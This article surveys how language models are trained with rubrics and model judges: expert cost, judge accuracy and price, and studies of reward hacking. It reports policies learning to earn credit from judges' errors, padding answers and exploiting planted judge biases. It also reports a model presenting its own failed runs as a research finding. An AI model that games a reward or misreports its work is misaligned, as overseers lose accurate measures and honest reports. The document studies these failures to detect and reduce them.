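- **Answer C** argues, with evidence from the company's existing customers, that 9% of sales to carmakers is realistic, and advises it to enter.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends against entering | +10 | no | yes | no |
| Estimates achievable revenue at 13 to 30.5 billion rupees | +8 | yes | no | no |
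| Puts the market at about 435 billion rupees | +5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Explains that long contracts limit sales to carmakers | +5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Names at least two competitors | +2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Proposes a factory or a joint venture | −8 | no | no | no |
| **Total (maximum 30)** | | **20** | **22** | **12** |

Answer A is probably the most useful of the three, because the client learns that the 10% target is out of reach and gets an achievable plan. But it scores lower than B, which leaves out the central calculation. C may be too optimistic, but its main argument gets no points no matter how good the evidence for it is.

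The expert could replace the first criterion with "Shows that the 10% target is out of reach, or defends the market shares that would make it reachable." The second could ask for a revenue estimate and its assumptions without fixing the range. A would then earn all 30 points, and C could too. But the judge would have to decide whether C had defended its 9%, and two consultants might disagree about that. The original criteria were easy to grade consistently because the expert had already settled the question on which consultants could differ.

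### Comparing whole answers instead

Experts can also judge work without a list of criteria. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts from 44 occupations to compare unlabeled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by professionals, and say which was better. An expert who compares whole answers can reward a good approach that nobody foresaw.

The drawback is that graders agree less often. Two experts agreed 71% of the time on average, and an automated grader from OpenAI agreed with the experts 66% of the time. This measure gives half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Two people picking winners by coin toss would score 50%, so 71% is only moderate. Later papers have used general-purpose models as judges on the same tasks. *WorkFactory* uses them to rank models after training, and in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three small models from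 different companies agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time.

Experts who compare whole answers can also overlook serious faults that a checklist would make harder to miss. Lau and colleagues asked bankers which of two AI deliverables they preferred and checked their choices against the rubric scores. The preferred deliverable had the higher score 97.8% of the time when the two models were far apart in ability, and 75.9% of the time when they were closer. Many of the bankers later admitted that they had missed critical points, such as whether the key figures in a spreadsheet were live formulas or typed in.

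A comparison also doesn't show that the better answer is good enough to use. Bankers who rated deliverables from two of the best models of early 2026 considered none ready to send without changes.

### What expert time costs

Reviewing one piece of AI work took the GDPval experts an average of 109 minutes, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86. Doing the task from scratch took 404 minutes, or $361. Both amounts use the median wage for each occupation, which the researchers say probably understates what such experienced people cost. Even at $86 each, having experts give the more than five million verdicts used to train DeepSeek-R1 would have cost over $430 million.

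With a rubric, experts do their work once per task instead of once per answer. The 172 bankers who built BankerToolBench worked more than 5,700 hours, or about 57 hours for each finished assignment. At $50 an hour, roughly the rate implied by the GDPval figures, that is $2,850 per assignment, though bankers would cost considerably more. The model judge grades each deliverable for about 50 cents. On these figures, the rubric becomes cheaper than expert review after 34 answers, which is a small number for reinforcement learning.

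Lau and colleagues tested whether their rubrics could train a model, although they released the benchmark for evaluation and advise against training on it. Two small Qwen models attempted each of the 100 assignments 16 times. The researchers trained on the attempts at 80 assignments and kept the other 20 assignments for testing. They tried Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse attempts. Because each attempt took so long to run and grade, they reused the same attempts throughout training instead of generating new ones as the model improved.

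| Average rubric score on the 20 test assignments | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 3% |
| After Dr. GRPO | 13% | 12% |
| After DPO | 11% | 14% |

The scores rose severalfold but remained low. GPT-5.4, the best model in the main evaluation, averaged about 58% on the full benchmark. More than half of the small models' attempts before training had earned nothing, often because they produced no usable files. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to submit something the judge could grade, and the trained models did use their tools more often. The researchers read some of the new attempts and found no sign of reward hacking. They don't rule it out, because the same judge supplied both the rewards and the test scores, and it sometimes passes work that should fail.

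## From criteria to reward: training with a model as judge

In rubric-based training, a judge model decides which criteria each answer meets, a formula turns its verdicts into a reward, and GRPO adjusts the policy. Only a small trial has used the banking rubrics this way. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where HealthBench supplies thousands of rubrics, and some comes from law and finance.

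### One step of training

Take the parent's question about the two-year-old with a fever, and suppose the rubric has four criteria:

- lists the warning signs that call for urgent care (+8)
- asks whether the child is drinking normally (+5)
- explains how to keep the child comfortable (+3)
- recommends leftover antibiotics (−6)

The policy writes several answers, and the judge marks each criterion as met or not met for each one. HealthBench then uses this formula:

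reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

An answer that lists the warning signs, asks about drinking and recommends leftover antibiotics earns (8 + 5 − 6) ÷ (8 + 5 + 3) = 7/16, or about 0.44.

PRBench, the benchmark of law and finance questions, has a variant that keeps the reward between 0 and 1. It adds the size of the penalties to both the numerator and the denominator, so the same answer earns (7 + 6) ÷ (16 + 6) = 13/22, or about 0.59. Replacing the penalty with a criterion worth +6 for *not* recommending antibiotics would give the same result.

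The answer scores higher under the second formula, but GRPO treats it the same way. Both formulas start from the same points, then shift and scale them by amounts that are fixed for the prompt. GRPO cancels these changes when it subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation.

| Answer | Criteria met | Points | HealthBench formula | PRBench variant | Advantage under either |
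|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8, +5, −6 | 7 | 0.44 | 0.59 | −0.32 |
| B | +8, +5, +3 | 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.59 |
| C | +8 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.64 | −0.11 |
| D | +3 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.41 | −1.17 |

The choice of formula still affects average scores across many prompts. It also affects training methods that skip dividing by the standard deviation, such as Dr. GRPO.

GRPO applies one advantage to the whole answer, so this step discourages A's list of warning signs along with its advice about antibiotics. Training can separate the two only over many groups, as answers that include the list but omit the antibiotic advice keep scoring higher.

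The effect of a judge's mistake depends on which answer and criterion it involves. If the judge overlooks the antibiotics in A, A's score rises to 13 points, which puts it ahead of C and gives it an advantage of +0.61. If the judge instead credits A and C with advice on comfort that neither contains, it makes two mistakes, but the four answers keep the same order.

### Rubrics written from reference answers

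In *Rubrics as Rewards* (July 2025, and at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the rubrics as well as apply them. They collected about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts, each with a reference answer. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones. The models were told to write 7 to 20 criteria per question and wrote 7.5 on average. Each criterion was labeled essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

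In one question, the model must work out how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units for a full correction, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 to avoid correcting too fast. One essential criterion requires the formula, and another requires a dose of about 150. An answer with a different cautious starting dose fails the second criterion. The rubric gives partial credit where an answer key would give none, but it still bases the correct starting dose on a single reference answer.

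The researchers tried two ways of scoring. In the *explicit* version, the judge marks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the marks using fixed weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In the *implicit* version, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10.

They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 16 answers per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with training on the same kind of 1-to-10 rating without a rubric, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20% to about 26%. The implicit version did best overall. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and factually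 correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

GPT-4o-mini both assigned the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the larger gain may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The multiple-choice test mostly avoids this problem because it is scored against known answers.

A second experiment shows more clearly where the gain came from. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

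| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses rating against a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric raises scores by about eight points, and combining them adds about four more. Models given a reference answer wrote rubrics that trained the policy about as well as physicians' rubrics did. This is encouraging for anyone who can't pay for 57 hours of bankers' time per task, though the method still requires a good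 answer to start from.

Apparently the same recipe scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another, so differences of a point or so are probably noise. In the second comparison, keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%.

Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models struggle to anticipate which mistakes an answer will contain. The wording of the pitfalls may also be a reason. They say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that meeting one adds to the reward, but the pitfall in the bicarbonate example begins "Does not mention the risks" of correcting too fast. A judge that took this literally would mark it as met when an answer left out the warning, and the explicit formula would then add points for the omission.

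Rubrics helped all four judges the researchers compared, but by different amounts. With the smallest, Qwen-7B-Instruct, as the judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% when rubrics were used and 22.0% when they weren't. With the 14-billion-parameter version as the judge, it scored 25.0% with rubrics and 24.9% without.

### Rubrics that change during training

In these experiments, each rubric stayed the same throughout training. This becomes a problem as the policy improves, because a criterion that every answer meets no longer distinguishes between them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes several methods that update the criteria. EvoLM, for example, builds pairs of better and worse answers from the policy's own output. It treats a rubric as good if a fixed judge using it scores the better answer well above the worse one. Another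 method, RLCER, writes criteria for both the policy's reasoning steps and its final answer.

Updating the rubric can keep the reward informative, but it also means the policy is no longer trained against a fixed standard. Shan and Shao warn that the criteria can drift as the policy and the rubric adapt to each other. For professional work, someone would have to check that experts would still accept the new criteria.

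In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. They gave the judge source material that the policy never saw, so the judge could check answers against it instead of relying on its own knowledge. After training with GRPO, a small Llama model earned 71.7% of the available reward on held-out rubrics and improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks from outside the document collection. The same setup would suit a legal memo or a company report, where the judge could consult the case file.

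### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better model

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested the intuitive idea that a policy learns more from a judge that makes fewer mistakes. They used HealthBench and PRBench's law and finance questions. They screened 52 models as judges, chose 12, and used them to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained only the 8-billion-parameter model on the law and finance questions.

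The *reference panel* consisted of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. These stronger judges graded the finished policies, but their verdicts were not used as rewards in training. All three gave the same verdict on 81.5% of 454 HealthBench criteria. Two experts in rubric data checked 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors, but otherwise no human graded the answers.

The table shows results on a mix of hard and easier HealthBench tasks. F1 measures how well a judge's "met" verdicts match the panel's, where 1 is a perfect match. The remaining columns show the trained policies' scores, averaged over the panel.

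| Training judge | F1 | 8-billion policy | 1.7-billion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 flash preview | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.03 |

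Grok 4.20 agreed with the panel less often than GPT oss 20B did, but the policy trained with Grok as judge scored nine points higher. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had the same F1, but the larger policy scored 0.45 after training with Gemma and 0.11 after training with Qwen. Agreement was still informative at the bottom of the range, where training with LFM2 24B, the weakest judge, barely improved the larger policy.

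The choice of judge mattered more for the smallest policy. Its score on the mixed tasks fell after training with seven of the 11 judges that had completed runs, and rose only with the two Gemma models and Gemini.

In finance, training with six of the eight judges raised the policy's score from 0.23 to 0.45 or 0.46, although those judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.80. Training with GPT oss 120B, which had an F1 of 0.76, raised the policy's score to only 0.38. In law, training with the seven judges raised the policy's score from 0.30 to between 0.37 and 0.43.

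A plausible explanation is that F1 counts every criterion equally, while GRPO training depends on how the weighted scores rank answers to the same prompt. A lenient judge that gives every answer credit for the same criterion can have a poor F1 and still rank them correctly. A judge with a better F1 might miss the one serious fault that should have put an answer last. Plesner and colleagues make the general point about relative scores, but they did not test which mistakes caused which results.

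Agreement, measured by F1, accounted for 47% of the variation between judges when Qwen3 8B was excluded, and simple accuracy accounted for 65%. For the 8-billion-parameter policy alone, with Qwen3 8B included, F1 accounted for about 7%. Agreement on a fixed set of answers therefore does little to predict the worst failures. A short trial run with each candidate judge would probably be a safer test, because it would expose a collapse directly.

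### What a cheap judge saves

Grading 1,000 HealthBench answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $0.08 with GPT oss 20B. A HealthBench run involves about 96,000 answers, so at these rates grading would cost about $12,800 with Claude and $43 with Gemma. Claude cost nearly 300 times as much as Gemma but used only about four times as many tokens, so most of the difference comes from the price of each token.

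Plesner and colleagues highlight two ways of choosing a judge and compare each with the best judge they tested in the same setting.

| Choice | Saving on grading | Average gap from the best judge | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Gemma 4 26B | 98.8% | 1.0 points | 95% |
| Cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy | 99.7% | 2.7 points | 82% |

Some losses were larger than the averages. On the mixed HealthBench tasks, the cheapest acceptable judge fell 6.2 points short of the best and produced only 46% of the possible improvement.

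The first choice also benefits from hindsight, because the researchers picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing which policies did well. Most comparisons rest on single training runs, so gaps of one or two points may be chance. Nobody trained a policy with Claude, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 as the judge, because that would have cost too much. The savings are relative to what grading with those models would have cost, and the experiments can't show whether training with them would have produced a better policy. Still, the results support trying an inexpensive judge first, at least for small models.

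### Runs that collapsed

Qwen3 8B failed as a judge for all three policies. The largest policy's score fell from 0.16 to 0.08 on the hard HealthBench tasks and from 0.33 to 0.11 on the mixed tasks. The cause is unknown. Only one policy was the same model as the judge, so the failure wasn't limited to a model judging itself. A simple preference for the Qwen family's writing doesn't explain it either, because the much larger Qwen3 235B judged the same policies without a collapse.

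When LFM2 24B judged the smallest policy, the policy's average answer shrank from 808 tokens early in training to about one token by step 49. An answer that short can hardly meet any positive criterion, so either the judge was rewarding nearly empty replies or the training had become unstable in some other way.

In law and finance, answers grew under every judge, from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900, just below the limit of 5,000. By the end, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of answers, depending on the run. Plesner and colleagues could not tell how much of the added text was useful. Because the final scores come from policies whose answers were often cut off, a judge that encouraged somewhat shorter answers might have had an advantage.

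### Stretching a hundred expert judgments

Even a free judge needs criteria that reflect what experts want. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), at the investment company Vanguard, propose a way to get these criteria with little expert time in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. The model they train rewrites a user's question so that a search system finds the right documents.

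The method has four steps:

1. Experts grade about 100 rewritten questions from 0 to 2 and explain their grades.
2. The researchers turn the explanations into a rubric with four criteria: keeping the user's meaning (weight 0.35), keeping important names and numbers (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15).
3. They check that a judge using the rubric ranks the rewrites as the experts did.
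4. GRPO trains the policy on a mixture of the rubric score and an automatic retrieval score.

The mixed reward is

reward = *a* × retrieval score + (1 − *a*) × rubric score

The judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. If a rewrite gets 2, 1, 1 and 2, its rubric score is 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75. With a retrieval score of 0.4 and *a* set to 0.7, the reward is 0.28 + 0.225, or about 0.51.

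Graded scores like this help GRPO because they are less likely to be identical across a group. Suppose each answer has a probability *p* of passing a yes-or-no check. The chance that all *G* answers in a group get the same reward, and so teach the policy nothing, is

*p*<sup>G</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>G</sup>

For a hard question with *p* = 0.1 and eight answers, that is about 43%.

| Method | Answer in the top three results | Groups with differing rewards |
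|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% | – |
| Training on hit or miss | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Training on the graded retrieval score | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Training on the mixed reward | 73.6% to 74.0% | 43.9% to 44.6% |

The graded retrieval score made far more groups useful for training, but the policy's rewrites did no better than the original questions. Adding the rubric improved results by about two points, and the exact mix of rubric and retrieval score made little difference. Two judges not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher. Bansal and colleagues emphasize the gain of about six points over training with a reward that records only a hit or a miss, but the rewriter trained that way did worse than no rewriting.

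The experiment also doesn't fully address the problem that motivated it. It used Natural Questions, a public set of factual questions, and no financial data. The retrieval score, which made up between 55% and 85% of the mixed reward, checks whether a document contains the known answer, so a firm could not compute it for questions with no recorded answer. The rubric is probably the most transferable part, but Bansal and colleagues checked it on the same sample of rewrites they had derived it from. A fresh set of expert grades would show whether it works on new cases.

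### Blind spots and self-preference in judges

A model that cannot do a task well may also be a poor judge of it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of the tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A model that makes this mistake in its own research might well accept it when judging another model's work. The two best models in that round met 65% of the criteria on average, so a weighted sum would have given them a reward of roughly 0.65, even though a manager would have rejected or revised every piece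 of work.

Judges can also favor their own writing, a bias called self-preference. An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4 and two weaker models rate summaries from different sources, and found GPT-4 much better than the others at recognizing its own. Progress since then doesn't seem to have solved the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

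Some of this bias cancels out in GRPO. All the answers in a group come from the same policy, and if the judge adds the same bonus to each, the advantages don't change. The bias matters when some answers resemble the judge's own writing more than others do, because training then pulls the policy toward the judge's style. It also matters when the reward comes from comparing the policy's answer with a professional's, because a judge that prefers model-written work could reward the policy for moving away from the better example.

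Evaluation is more exposed, because it compares policies that learned from different judges. Results from Plesner and colleagues may hint at this. On the mixed tasks, policies trained with Google's Gemma 4 26B as judge trailed the best by 0.3 points when Google's Gemini graded them, 1.1 with GPT-5.5 and 2.0 with Claude. Policies trained with GPT oss 20B, an OpenAI model, trailed by 1.9 points with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 2.1 with Gemini and 5.0 with Claude. In both cases the gap was smallest when the grader and the training judge came from the same company, although differences this small could easily be chance.

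## How models exploit rubrics and judges

A policy can raise its rubric score without writing better answers by exploiting the judge's errors or gaps in the rubric. Suppose one criterion for the parent's question about the feverish child is "asks whether the child is drinking normally." If the policy writes "keep offering water" and the judge wrongly marks the criterion as met, training will encourage more answers like it. The policy can also meet every criterion and still write a bad answer, for example if the rubric doesn't penalize burying the advice to call an ambulance under several pages of tips. A more careful judge would catch the mistake about drinking but wouldn't correct the omission from the rubric.

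Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured judge errors and rubric gaps separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. In each field, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the results. On the model's answers before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in each field.

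### Credit for things the answer did not do

Every 25 training steps, the researchers graded the policy's answers to the same 300 test prompts and looked at which criteria the training judge had started to credit since the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that every member of the panel rejects:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

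Suppose that, in the reply to the parent, the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 8, 5 and 3, and the whole panel rejects the one worth 5. The exploitation rate is then 5 ÷ 16, or 31%.

| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine. With the weak judge, their rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

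The rise in the rate is better evidence of reward hacking than the level is. An inconsistent judge will credit a criterion at one check, refuse it at the next and credit it again later, and each time the credit returns, it counts as new. But the rate would also rise if the policy ran out of real improvements while the judge kept making mistakes at the same pace.

HealthBench provides a separate check because physicians wrote its rubrics and neither training judge graded it. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450, even though its training reward was still rising. With the strong judge, the score peaked at 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. The first policy therefore lost about a fifth of its gain to the weak judge's errors, but it still finished well above its starting score.

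The panel can also be wrong. Measured against medical experts' verdicts, its members had macro F1 scores of 79.7 to 80.9, while the strong training judge scored 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. The strong judge was therefore about as accurate as the panel's members, and some of the errors attributed to it may be the panel's. Requiring all three members to reject a credit reduces this risk. However, the experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models, and the trained policies' answers may be harder to judge.

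### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and had GPT-5.4 explain what the judge had failed to enforce in each case. The explanations fell into three groups of similar size. With the parent's question, the errors might look like this:

| Error | Share | Criterion | Reply that wrongly earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a requirement passes for the whole | 36.0% | Lists the warning signs and says where to take the child if one appears | Lists the warning signs only |
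| Something unstated passes for stated | 34.6% | Asks whether the child is drinking normally | Says to keep offering water |
| Something related passes for the thing itself | 29.4% | Says to work out the dose from the child's weight | Says to choose the dose by age |

Judges credited partial answers even though their instructions told them to fail a criterion if any required part was missing. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. PRBench's rule that each criterion should test one thing would probably help, since an answer could no longer meet one part of a criterion and miss another.

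Judges can also be biased toward features unrelated to the criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced such biases themselves so that they would know the cause of any hacking. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after ordinary training, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

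The policy learned to exploit the planted bias in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. In professional work, citations, caveats and tidy headings are more common in good answers, so a judge's bias toward any of them would probably be among the first things a policy exploited.

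### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Having three frontier models grade every test answer is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no judge at all. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each test prompt. Then they calculate how probable those same answers are under the policy with the rubric in view and without it:

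gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

Both averages are per token. If the average is −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap close to zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

The gap kept closing until the end of training with the strong judge, but with the weak judge it stalled or widened again partway through, at about the time the panel's scores stopped improving. This change was not visible in the training judge's scores, which rose almost to the end. Across the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97.

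A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, though the benefit was small in these experiments. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping where the gap was narrowest lost at most 0.13% in reward from the panel, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training judge's score was highest.

In the same test, when the untrained model could see the medical rubric, the panel gave its answers about 75% of the available reward. After training with the weak judge, it never got above 38% without seeing the rubric. The model could already do most of what the criteria required, so rubric training may largely teach a model which points graders expect to find. The signal also uses an answer written to satisfy the rubric as its ideal, so it can't show that the rubric is incomplete.

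### Higher scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for rubric gaps by comparing the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original model on 500 prompts. With the rubrics, a panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%.

The judges without rubrics also rated five qualities and gave an overall score, all from 1 to 7. The last column shows how the ratings changed when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts.

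| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −0.24 |

Training made the answers more complete but worse in most other respects. Their average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The overall rating fell with both judges, but about twice as much with the weak one.

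The judges without rubrics weren't entirely neutral. Their instructions asked them to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for medicine, but they favor the original model. Without them, the judges might have preferred that model less often.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal using criteria that physicians wrote. Training Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's usual criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that test whether an answer gets the main decision right for the patient. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One of them required that the referral not be buried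 in verbose text.

The grader in that experiment was again a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When DeepSeek and a GPT model compared medical answers without a rubric, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model's answers 66% of the time and the GPT model did so 94% of the time. In science, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model's answers only about 1% of the time, while the GPT model preferred them 90% of the time. The evidence for harm is therefore much stronger in medicine. The disagreement in science also shows that a model's overall preference can be a poor substitute for a professional's.

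### Why the answers get worse

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics give too much weight to what an answer includes. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% was for avoiding faults, such as incorrect medical statements. This imbalance is understandable, since an expert can list what a good answer should contain far more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoiding criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

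As the researchers say, this evidence is correlational. They didn't train a policy on more balanced rubrics to see whether its answers stayed accurate. When the policy met more presence criteria for a given prompt, its answer tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false didn't change. This suggests that false claims increased mainly because the answers made more claims overall.

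The decline was smaller on HealthBench prompts, and a likely reason is that those answers grew less, to 1.7 times their original length. HealthBench's own rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of their weight on presence, but that can't explain the difference. The same policy wrote both sets of answers after training on the same RubricHub rubrics, and the judges weren't using HealthBench's rubrics, so the smaller decline doesn't support the theory.

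*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests whether the fault lies instead in adding up the points. In a weighted sum, a policy can miss the most important decision and make up the loss with easier points. A legal memo that covers twelve relevant issues but overlooks the deadline for filing the claim would lose very little of its score.

The researchers saw this incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescored them. Naming one more checklist item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points.

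They then kept the criteria word for word but sorted them into groups, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Suppose a rubric has three criteria about urgency and three about home care, each worth one point. An answer that meets five of the six earns 0.83 under a weighted sum. Grouped scoring gives it 0.5, because the group with the unmet criterion earns no credit.

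| Medical training, Qwen3-4B | Score on the physicians' separate criteria |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with penalties | 36.8 |

Since the criteria stayed the same, the way of combining them must have caused part of the damage. Shortening the answers barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. The result also supports Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a single rating based on the whole rubric worked better than adding up separate marks.

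But even the best of these rewards recovered less than 40% of the loss. Points still add up across groups, and answers under the best method averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Missing penalties could account for some of the unrecovered loss. The two explanations are compatible, so a designer has reason to act on both.

### Whether cheap judges are still good enough

These results limit what one can conclude from Plesner and colleagues, who found that cheaper judges often train policies about as well as more expensive ones. The findings are compatible because a judge that makes errors can still broadly improve a policy. Even with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the panel's own rubric score for the medical policy rose from about 0.25 to 0.36.

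However, Plesner and colleagues evaluated their policies by having stronger judges apply the same kind of rubric. This can reveal the training judge's errors but not gaps in the rubric. If answers had become longer and less accurate in ways that no criterion covered, the policies would have looked just as successful.

The study therefore supports using a cheaper judge, but it doesn't show that the rubric can be trusted. Some of the savings could pay for professionals to compare a sample of answers from before and after training, without seeing the rubric. Even a few dozen comparisons could reveal a reversal as large as the one in medicine.

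### Leaving out criteria at random

The simplest fix is to change which criteria count at each training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, argue that a policy finds shortcuts easily because meeting the same criteria earns the same points every time. If "well organized" always earns a point, for example, the policy can get that point by opening every answer with a bulleted summary. Their method ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria, chosen anew at each step.

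Every answer to a prompt must be scored on the same subset of criteria, because GRPO compares the answers with one another. If half the criteria are dropped, an answer that leads its group because of one criterion keeps its lead only about half the time, while an answer that is better on many criteria nearly always keeps it. Dropout therefore rewards narrow tricks less reliably than broad improvements, although the researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

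GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training of the Qwen3 models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the trained models' answers on different benchmarks. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Field | Criteria used at each step | Best score | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | All | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | All | 67.5 | 50.4 |
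| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

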